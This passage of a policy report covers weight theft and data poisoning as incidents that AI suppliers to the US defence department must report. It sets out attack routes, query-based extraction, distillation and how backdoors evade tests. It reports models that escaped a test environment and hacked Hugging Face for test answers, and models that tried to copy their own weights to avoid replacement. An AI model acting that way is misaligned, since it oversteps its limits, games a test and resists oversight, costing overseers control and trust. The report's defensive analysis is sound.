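# Theft of model weights and data poisoning as reportable AI security incidents

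## Background on model weights, training data and incident reporting

Two US Senate bills from 2026 would require companies that sell advanced AI to the Department of Defense to report certain security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the first, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, in June. Her office's summary, *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026), gives data poisoning and the theft of model weights as its examples. In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks of Indiana proposed the second bill, which has the same time limit for incidents such as weight theft, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

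Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and the software to run them can use the model. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change a model's behaviour. Weight theft or data poisoning can happen long before a soldier or an analyst uses the model, at a company's data centre or on a public website.

### How a company makes and delivers a model

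A language model is in effect a very long formula. It converts text into numbers, combines those numbers with its weights by multiplying and adding, and produces a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.

The weights begin as random numbers, and training sets them. The training program feeds the model a passage, looks at the probability p that the model gave to the token that really comes next, and scores the error as −log p, which is small when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. Then it adjusts all the weights at once:

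new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient of the error)

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope shows how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. The program uses these slopes to adjust the weights, repeating the process over trillions of tokens, and nobody sets a weight by hand. Every passage in the data changes the weights slightly, so a person who controls some of the data has some influence over the finished model. An engineer cannot tell just by inspecting the weights which passage had which effect.

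Companies first collect data by copying web pages, books and computer code into their own storage and buying or commissioning more, then filter out duplicates and junk. There are no weights to steal at this point, but an attacker can reach the data in the company's storage, which takes a break-in or an insider, or at the original source, which may take only the ability to edit a web page. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, named the poisoning of web-scale training data as a route into military systems.

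In pre-training, the long first phase, thousands of chips process this data for weeks or months. The weights sit in the chips' memory and travel over the network between them, so anyone with enough control of the cluster can access them. The program also saves the weights to disk at intervals so that the company does not lose the whole run to a hardware fault. Each saved copy, or checkpoint, is a working model, and a long run can leave many of them in storage. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive and would take about four and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Anyone with write access to that storage could also alter a checkpoint directly, without changing the training data.

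Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as sample conversations or human ratings of the model's answers. It turns a general text predictor into an assistant that behaves in particular ways. Because the set is smaller, each altered example can have a greater effect on the model. The customer may supply the data, which creates a separate risk that it leaks. Khlaaf warned that if the military fine-tunes a commercial model on critical data, outsiders may be able to extract some of that data just by studying the model's answers.

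Before releasing a model, the company evaluates it with test questions and software that scores the results. Testers often need only to send queries, but the evaluation system holds or calls a copy of the model. An intruder who changed the questions or the scoring could make a damaged model pass.

Hosting means loading the finished weights onto the servers that answer users. Users see only the text they send and the text they receive, but every data centre that runs the model holds a copy of the weights. The data centre may belong to a cloud provider rather than the company that trained the model. The company also adds safety filters and a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that precedes each conversation. These additions can strongly affect the model's output. In July 2025 Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and produced other antisemitic text, which Khlaaf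 traced to a system prompt that xAI's staff had changed.

Attackers have two further routes after a model is released. The first is through updates, because the mechanism that delivers a new version of a model can deliver a tampered one. Companies also replace their models often, so the model running in autumn may not be the one that passed its tests in spring. The second route is through retrieval, in which software looks up documents in a collection when the model is used and gives them to the model along with the question. A false document in the collection can produce a false answer. Although this doesn't change the model's weights, Gillibrand's June bill puts tampering with such collections in the same item as tampering with training data.

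### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify attacks by the property they damage. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or copy something, integrity means that only authorised people can change it, and availability means that it works when its users need it. A bill text from July (U.S. Senate, 2026) applies these properties to AI. It defines an AI security vulnerability as a weakness that a third party could exploit to subvert one of them without authorisation, and lists data poisoning and model theft among the techniques.

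Weight theft is a breach of confidentiality. It is usually called exfiltration, which means copying data out of a system without authorisation. The thief makes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the owner's model gives the same answers as before and users have nothing to notice.

Data poisoning compromises a model's integrity. The company still has sole possession of the model, but the model has learned something an outsider wanted it to learn. The change may be broad, such as worse answers on some subject, or it may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. A backdoored model can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

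Attacks on availability, such as deleting the weights or flooding the servers with requests, are easy to spot because the service stops. Attacks on confidentiality or integrity, such as weight theft and data poisoning, can leave the service running normally, and customers may learn of them only if someone who can see the company's internal systems tells them.

### The parts of a reporting duty

Laws that require companies to report incidents vary widely in detail, but their drafters must all settle the same few questions.

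The first question is who must report. A covered contractor is a company that a law or bill requires to report. A drafter can define the term by what the company makes or by how much it sells. Gillibrand's June bill covers suppliers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, as the Secretary of Defense designates them. The October bill adds a dollar threshold. Vincent reported that it would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. A threshold spares small firms some paperwork, but weights stolen from a firm below it are just as useful to a thief.

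A covered incident is one that the law requires a company to report, and it matters a great deal whether this includes failed attempts. Large companies face attempted intrusions constantly, and a duty to report all of them would overwhelm whoever receives the reports. Most laws therefore set a materiality threshold, the degree of seriousness below which an event need not be reported. If the threshold is high, the early signs of a theft go unreported. Any threshold involves a trade-off between these two problems, and companies will interpret an unclear one in their own favour.

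The reporting clock is the time a company has to report an incident after discovering it. If an intruder copies a checkpoint on March 1 and the company finds out at noon on September 1, a report under a 72-hour rule is due at noon on September 4. A company that meets that deadline has complied in full, even though the theft happened six months earlier. A short clock also means that first reports contain little detail, since investigators rarely know after three days how the intruder got in. Under the June bill, the company therefore reports what it knows at the time and provides updates later.

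The recipient matters because an office can act only on the reports it receives. A report might go to a regulator, a cybersecurity agency, the police or the customer. Under the June bill, reports would go to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, with copies to other defence offices and a notice to Congress.

The last element of incident reporting is the protection a report receives after it is submitted. A useful report on stolen weights describes the security weakness the thief exploited, which may still be unfixed. It may also contain trade secrets or admissions that plaintiffs could use in a lawsuit. Rules can keep the report confidential, limit its use in court, or do both. Without any such protection, a company has good reason to disclose as little as the law permits.

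### How the Department of Defense obtains frontier AI

The Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since an executive order of September 2025, buys its most capable models from commercial companies. On July 14, 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The department orders work as needed under contracts of this type, so the $800 million total was the most it could spend under the four awards.

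The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The contracts were for prototypes in fields from logistics to intelligence and combat. Under them, the Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions and the threats it faces, and the companies would tell it how their models perform and forecast the risks of upcoming ones.

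Ordinary staff use these models through GenAI.mil, a web platform that the department opened in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Almost 1.7 million people had used it by July, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. The platform at first offered only Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on August 31, 2026. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data.

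Classified work runs on separate networks. The War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on these networks: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The U.S. Senate's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) dates the announcement to May 1, 2026. The announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, refers to Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's labels for its classified environments, and to uses that include helping commanders make decisions. Some of the eight companies train their own models, while others mainly provide the chips or cloud servers that run models.

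Anthropic is missing from the list because of a dispute over the terms of military use, which went to court. Its models had been deeply embedded in the Defense Department's classified systems, and replacing them took months. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of Anthropic's classified workloads had moved to other suppliers by September 10, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He called relying on a single model a mistake. Using several suppliers protects the department if one falls behind or falls out with it, but it also gives an intruder more companies to target.

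### What the department can see for itself

In most of these arrangements, the company trains the model and keeps control of the weights. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop in 2025, "we do not share our model weights." OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only service for classified work, in which OpenAI runs and updates the safety systems and keeps its own cleared engineers involved. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if companies had handed over raw weights, because the government could do far more with them than with access to the model alone. He also asked what would happen if China had got at the data behind a model an analyst was using for an intelligence assessment.

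The company that trained a model is usually the one to discover that its weights were stolen or its training data poisoned, if anyone does. An intruder who copies a checkpoint from a training cluster leaves traces in the company's logs, which the department does not monitor. A search for documents planted in the training data has to start in the company's storage. The department can test the models it uses and watch its own networks, but neither would reveal a theft at the company.

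The Pentagon's dependence on contractors for information is an old problem. Trope (2026), in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, cites a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that the Army and Air Force had trouble with their plans to maintain some equipment, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, because they had not secured rights to the technical data. The Pentagon now wants contractors to grant it the rights to modify and upgrade AI systems, without the original developer if necessary. Those rights would help it repair a model that it knew had been poisoned.

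The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a security policy for all AI used within the Department of Defense, covering data poisoning and unauthorised access among other risks, and orders new security requirements for AI purchases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Security requirements alone do not establish how the department would learn that a supplier's protection had failed.

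The department relies heavily, but not entirely, on suppliers to tell it about incidents. A model on a classified network needs a copy of its weights on hardware inside that network, where the department or its cloud provider might catch an intruder directly. NVIDIA publishes the weights of some of its models, so the department can keep and examine its own copy. Intelligence agencies may learn of a theft by watching the thief, and the June bill allows for incidents that the department discovers on its own. Otherwise, the department has to rely on what the supplier reports. Speaking to The Intercept about the companies' risk forecasts, Khlaaf called it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the risks of their own products, and wanted independent assessment instead.

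## What counts as theft of model weights

Weight theft means obtaining a usable copy of a model's non-public weights without permission from whoever controls them. It counts as theft even if the thief never runs or sells the copy. A copy is usable if it can run on the thief's own hardware and give roughly the same answers as the original. A compressed copy with rounded weights counts because it usually performs almost as well.

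*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, is still the standard work on the subject and has a wider scope. It covers the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, so its list of attacks includes ways to imitate a model from outside. That scope suits a guide for security teams, who want to stop all of these attacks. A reporting rule needs a narrower definition, because a company has to decide within days whether an event falls under it.

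Incomplete copies are hard to classify. Half a checkpoint won't run, because each layer of a model feeds the next, but a company that catches a transfer halfway often can't tell whether the thief already has the other half. A rule that required proof of a complete copy would miss many thefts in progress, so it makes more sense to count a partial copy of the weight files as theft until the company can show otherwise.

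### What a thief gains and lacks

A thief who has the weights can run the model. According to RAND, this takes only computing power and knowledge of the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. In 2024 RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, reportedly cost $78 million, which at RAND's rate would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy.

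Most of the company's safeguards don't apply to a stolen copy of the model, because its filters, usage logs and account bans work on the company's own servers, which the thief doesn't use. The copy still tends to refuse dangerous requests, because fine-tuning built that behavior into the weights. With more fine-tuning, the thief can remove it and adapt the model to their own purposes.

Possession of the weights, known as white-box access, also lets a thief study the model in a way that customers can't. A customer looking for inputs that make the model fail has to guess, send a query and look at the answer, but a thief can use gradients to calculate which small change to an input would do the most to push the model towards a wrong answer. If an army relies on the model, an adversary with the stolen weights can test attacks on an exact copy before using them.

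A thief who steals a model's weights does not get its training data. A model memorises fragments of that data, but nobody can recover the whole collection from it. The thief also can't learn from the weights how the company chose the data, which experiments failed, or how its engineers kept thousands of chips working together for months. Without that knowledge, the thief can't easily build the next version, and the stolen one becomes outdated quickly because companies replace their models several times a year.

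Computing power is the other constraint, and how much it matters depends on who the thief is. Just holding a model with one trillion weights in memory, at two bytes per weight, takes 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Rounding each weight to half a byte reduces that to seven chips. An intelligence service that wants the model for a few hundred analysts can manage this easily. A company that wants to offer it to millions of customers needs data centres and would have to explain where the model came from.

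### Routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Each vector is a technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights, and a real theft would usually combine several. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of these vectors, though not necessarily against AI companies.

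Fifteen of the 38 attack methods are ordinary network intrusion. The attacker exploits a software flaw, steals or guesses a password, or breaks or bypasses the system that controls access. One of the simplest methods is to look for a spare copy. A company may guard its main store of weights closely but forget a checkpoint in a researcher's project folder.

Another five vectors involve people, through means such as bribery, extortion or getting an accomplice hired. RAND's experts disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Many employees need to work with a model every day, but few need the ability to copy it. A company can reduce the risk by giving staff an interface that lets them query or fine-tune the model but not read out the full set of weights.

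Attackers can get in through a company's suppliers, including the equipment and services it buys, the outside code it builds into its software, and the vendors that hold its information. Cloud hosts are also suppliers, and they own the machines on which many models run. Customers can be a weak point too. RAND treats a model that another organisation runs on its own premises as a separate environment to protect, and a model inside a classified military network fits that description.

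Seven vectors require physical access, ranging from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover of the building. Even an inexpensive device can be a serious threat. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the computer it is plugged into. Three more vectors cover eavesdropping, reaching networks with no outside connection, and picking up signals that hardware gives off as it works.

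The last five are specific to AI. Some are intrusions that exploit machine-learning software, such as a prompt that makes the server run the attacker's code. The category also includes model extraction and distillation, which use the model's answers instead of copying the weight files.

### How well companies protect their weights

RAND also proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system could probably stop.

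| Security level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and company insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable agencies |

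Each security level adds to the requirements of the one below it. At SL2, a company keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and logs every sensitive interaction with them. SL3 adds copy-resistant interfaces and reduces the number of people with access. SL4 adds hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave the weight store. The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for a military supplier because defence against foreign governments starts at SL4. Eight of the 38 attack vectors were probably feasible for states but out of reach for less capable attackers.

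There is little public information about which security levels companies have reached. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stricter protection for the weights, designed mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers, which corresponds roughly to SL3. In a later report on protecting algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind a model, RAND wrote that the measures at its lower levels resemble practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing." This guess covers only the easier levels, so it is not evidence of whether any company could keep out a determined state.

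Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a bill that would direct the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign theft and sabotage, including recommendations on weights, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. The bill would apply to models that could severely harm national security if stolen, such as those that match human experts at cyber operations.

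### Access without copying

A person can use a model without authorisation and without copying its weights. Someone with a stolen password can send it queries, and an intruder deeper in the network might run it on the company's own chips. The main reason to treat unauthorised use differently from theft is that these people lose the model once the company locks them out, while someone who has copied the weights keeps it for good. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. If an intruder had read access to the weight files for a month and the logs are incomplete, the company may never know whether the weights were copied.

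In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. The target was Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. According to the security firm ThreatDown, the models were taking a test of hacking ability and inferred that Hugging Face probably held the answers. They used stolen credentials and software flaws to reach its production database and retrieve the answers. The intrusion was serious and data was taken, but it was not weight theft because the models were after test answers.

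### Recovering part of a model through queries

Sometimes an outsider can calculate some of a model's weights from its answers. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The last step of a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers, h, by a matrix of weights, W, to give a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × h

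The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h has only d entries, where d is a few thousand. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only d independent directions, because everything in them comes from h. An attacker who collects the scores for more than d different prompts can count those directions and so learn d, the width of the model. The attacker can also recover W from the same scores, apart from an unknown d-by-d matrix that mixes its columns.

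"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. The paper estimates that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response, since the attack relied on details about token scores that most customers didn't need.

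The team obtained real weights without a break-in, but the attack falls short of the definition above because a single layer out of dozens can't run on its own. The definition depends on what the attacker ends up with, so recovering the entire model through queries would count as much as stealing a hard drive that holds it. Nobody has publicly extended the method to an entire large language model.

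### Distillation

Distillation is far more common than extraction and has caused much more argument. The distiller sends many prompts to a strong model, saves the answers and trains another model on them, using the same error measure, −log p, as for any other text. The new model learns to produce similar answers, but it contains no copy of the original's weights and may have a different size and architecture.

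Companies routinely and legitimately distill models, often to make cheap versions of their own. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

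The laboratories bought access through resellers, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

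In a letter to two senators dated June 10, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a later, larger campaign, according to a report carried by Euronext. The company alleged that they generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only around 26 per account, no more than a busy programmer might send, so each account could look normal on its own.

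Other American companies and the government have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reported. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that distillation campaigns let foreign developers release models that seem to equal American ones for far less money, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies and said they had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The agencies called these campaigns the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement,"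 according to CyberScoop.

Many people call this kind of distillation theft. A House bill is titled the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and Hansen (2026) supports it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* as a way to keep new technology from foreign entities. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), refers to "industrial-scale theft." Those who use the word argue that the developer spent heavily on abilities that a rival then acquired cheaply and dishonestly. Anthropic adds a security argument that the distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities can spread without them.

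Distillation and weight theft are different events with different consequences. A distiller gets an imitation of the model, which may be good at the tasks covered by the distiller's prompts and weaker elsewhere. An adversary who studies the imitation may learn something about the original's weaknesses, but can't be sure the two models share them. Distillation also doesn't make the developer's own weights any less secure.

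Distillation is also hard to distinguish from ordinary heavy use. Anthropic's example of a typical distillation prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, which the company conceded may seem harmless by itself. Only the pattern across tens of thousands of prompts revealed the distillation. If a reporting rule treated distillation as weight theft, a company would have to decide when heavy use became an incident, and it would probably be reporting campaigns almost continuously.

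The AI Cyber Defense Act, an October 2026 bill from Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the normal sharing around open models, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). Harrigan argued that China can stay six to 12 months behind for 5 to 10 percent of the cost. Johnson also noted that writers and artists are suing American AI companies, saying the companies trained on their work without permission.

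Osmonbekov (2026) reported that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Congress may well want to know about distillation campaigns, but it would do better to name distillation separately than to broaden the definition of "theft" to include it.

### Source code and chip designs

The best-known criminal case about stolen AI technology didn't involve weights, as far as the public record shows. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. While still working at Google, Ding was setting up an AI company in China, and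 he told potential investors he could copy Google's technology.

A jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret counts stood. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding was sentenced to a year minus a day in prison and would pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

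Ding took documents containing part of the know-how for training and serving large models, but no finished model, which is almost the reverse of what a weight thief takes. The documents might well be worth more than weights in the long run to a rival government with plenty of chips and engineers. But no one could use them to reproduce the answers of a system that the Pentagon uses, or to search that system for weaknesses.

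### Known thefts and leaks

Meta's Llama is the most famous case of leaked weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the model to researchers who applied for access, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later somebody posted the weights for anyone to download. Whoever leaked them may have been entitled to hold a copy but had no right to share it, and the people who downloaded it had no permission from Meta. This was weight theft under the definition above, even though nobody had to break into Meta.

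A second leak followed in January 2024, when an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral posted a compressed copy of one of Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive confirmed this. In 2024, RAND cited both events and counted one definite leak of a leading model and arguably a second.

A less famous case looks more like a burglary. In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI tools for writing and image generation, and got the weights of its image model. The weights were among the files that spread online afterwards. The model was nowhere near the frontier of general-purpose AI.

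As of December 2026, the publicly known cases are two leaks of leading language models by people who had access through a licence or a customer, and one break-in at a smaller company. There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing a leading model's weights from a frontier developer's own systems, whether by hacking or with an insider's help.

States may have stolen model weights without the public learning of it. Leaks become public because the leaker wants people to have the model, while a spy wants to keep it from others. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public record therefore shows that leaks by recipients are a real problem, but it is little help in estimating how often states have tried to steal weights or succeeded.

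### Copies that stay in the building

A definition of theft that requires the weights to leave the company's premises seems too narrow. Suppose an employee copies a model's weights to a private drive and leaves it in a desk drawer at work. No data has crossed the company's outer network, but the copy is outside the system that protected it, the company's logs no longer show who uses it, and the employee can take it home any evening.

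For a reporting rule, control of the copy is a more useful test of theft than motive, which may take weeks to establish. An employee who has a usable copy of the weights that the company did not agree to and can't monitor has stolen them. Suppose instead that an engineer mistakenly puts a checkpoint in the wrong folder, inside the company's storage and under its access rules. The engineer has broken a security policy and created a tempting target, but nobody has obtained weights they weren't allowed to have.

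### Open models and private versions of them

Nobody can steal the weights of a model that its developer has released to the public. According to RAND, there is no longer any value in securing specific copies of such a model. Comments on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) say the company used one, GLM 5.2, to analyse the July break-in on its own servers. It needed nobody's permission to have the weights. Breaking an open model's licence, for instance by selling the model where the licence forbids that, is a contract or copyright matter rather than theft. But if an intruder copies a checkpoint a month before its public release, that is theft, even if the harm is slight.

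Stealing a private version of an open model is weight theft. For example, a contractor might fine-tune an open model on classified intelligence reports for the Pentagon, and an intruder might steal the result. Anyone can download the original weights, but the contractor's changes are secret, and they are what the thief wanted. They may reveal what the military uses the model for, and possibly fragments of the reports themselves. The victim is the contractor or the Pentagon, and the original developer has lost nothing.

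The stolen file could also be very small. Engineers often fine-tune a model by leaving each large matrix of weights, W, as it is and training two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

new W = W + B × A

If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 262,000 weights, or 0.4 percent as many. At that ratio, the secret part of a 140-gigabyte model could be roughly half a gigabyte, small enough to send in a few seconds over a fast connection. A definition of theft that requires taking the whole model, or that applies only to very large files, would not cover the theft of this part. A law that covers only the suppliers of frontier models might not cover it either.

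### A model that copies its own weights

The hardest case for the definition is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control without any person telling it to. In tests that Apollo Research, an AI safety group, published in December 2024, some models tried to copy what appeared to be their weights to another server after finding notes that described the developer's plan to replace them. The files were fake and the scenarios were artificial. The models in the real Hugging Face break-in were looking for test answers, but a model trying to move its weights would need many of the same skills.

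If a hacker tricks a model into sending out its own weights, the hacker has committed ordinary theft. It is less clear whether a model sending out its weights with no outsider involved counts as theft, because theft normally requires a person to commit it and a model is not legally a person. The Senate bill text from July covers weaknesses that a third party could exploit, and a company's own model is not clearly a third party.

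Copying by the model itself should still count as theft, for a practical reason. A company that discovers two terabytes of its weights on an unknown server may not know for weeks whether a spy, an employee or the model put them there. In all three cases the weights are outside the company's control, and whoever runs or breaks into that server can take them. If the duty to report depended on who did the copying, the company could wait until it knew before telling anyone. The definition should therefore depend on where the copy is and who controls it.

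The objection to calling self-exfiltration "theft" is that the label hides the more alarming fact that the model copied its own weights out. If a person stole the weights, the company's customers can keep using the model with some extra caution, but if the model took them, customers have to ask whether the copy running on their own network might do the same. A report would therefore need to give the suspected cause as well as the loss of the weights, even if the company is still unsure of the cause.

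By the definition used here, a failed attempt is not a completed theft, and neither is a copy that gets no further than another machine in the same data centre, because the weights don't reach anyone else. But a customer who depends on the model can learn much more from a failed attempt to steal its weights than from one of the thousands of other failed hacks that a large company sees, because the attempt is evidence about the product itself.

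## What counts as data poisoning

Adding or altering training data counts as data poisoning only if the aim is to change the model's behaviour in a way the developer hasn't agreed to. The lack of agreement matters because developers routinely alter their own training data to change how the model behaves, for instance by filtering out spam. The definition should not require a break-in, because someone can plant text on their own website, which they have every right to edit, and the developer's software can then copy the page without anyone breaking a rule.

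Most specialists use NIST's vocabulary. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines a poisoning attack as interference with a model during its training. The attack is data poisoning when the attacker controls part of the training data, and model poisoning when the attacker controls the model's weights or the training process. This taxonomy is voluntary guidance, but it would be an obvious starting point for anyone drafting a law.

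### Broad damage, chosen targets and backdoors

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because users lose a working service even though the servers still respond. In a 2008 demonstration, researchers trained a spam filter on junk mail full of words that appear in legitimate messages, and the filter began to block legitimate messages too. Companies usually notice this damage because the model's scores on standard tests fall sharply.

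Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a few inputs that the attacker picks in advance. A criminal might want a malware scanner to mark one particular program as safe, or a business might want a chatbot to give false information about one rival. Malware scanners often learn from files that anyone can submit, while separate antivirus software labels those files as safe or dangerous. Researchers have found ways to poison models without controlling the labels.

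A backdoor responds to a trigger, which the attacker can put in any input. The first published example, BadNets in 2017, taught image classifiers to mislabel any picture with a small patch added. Another team later poisoned face recognition systems so that sunglasses or earrings worked as the trigger.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) contains a compact definition. Let V(x) equal 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. A backdoored model M then behaves as follows:

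M(x) = a normal model's output, if V(x) = 0

M(x) = r*, the output the attacker chose, if V(x) = 1

The second line describes the attack, and the first describes what keeps it hidden. With availability poisoning, the poisoned model M differs from a normal model on most inputs. With targeted poisoning, it differs on a short list of inputs that the attacker chose before training. A backdoor has no such list, because the attacker can add the trigger to inputs nobody had thought of when the model was trained.

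### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

An ordinary accuracy test consists almost entirely of inputs without the trigger. Suppose the trigger turns up by chance in a share q of ordinary inputs, and the test has n questions. The chance that the trigger appears in the test at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is one in a million and n is 10,000, that chance is about 1 percent. Even if the trigger did appear, one extra wrong answer would lower the model's score by a hundredth of a percentage point, which nobody would investigate.

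Testers who know the trigger can expose the backdoor with a few queries. Otherwise they have to guess it, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. Asking more ordinary questions hardly helps. Other methods examine the training data or the model's internal workings, but they also have limits.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on pre-training poisoning usually assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent. This was reassuring because large models train on so much text. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1 percent is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

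Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of data. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

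They chose a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase, which they could measure during pre-training without first turning the model into an assistant. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a string of random tokens. The team called this a denial-of-service attack, but it is a backdoor by the definition above, because the model writes normally until the trigger appears.

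The team measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p over all the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as hard to predict as random draws from 50 equally likely tokens. Each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger, and the team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size.

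The team gave each model 20 training tokens per parameter, so the corpus grew from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens in both cases:

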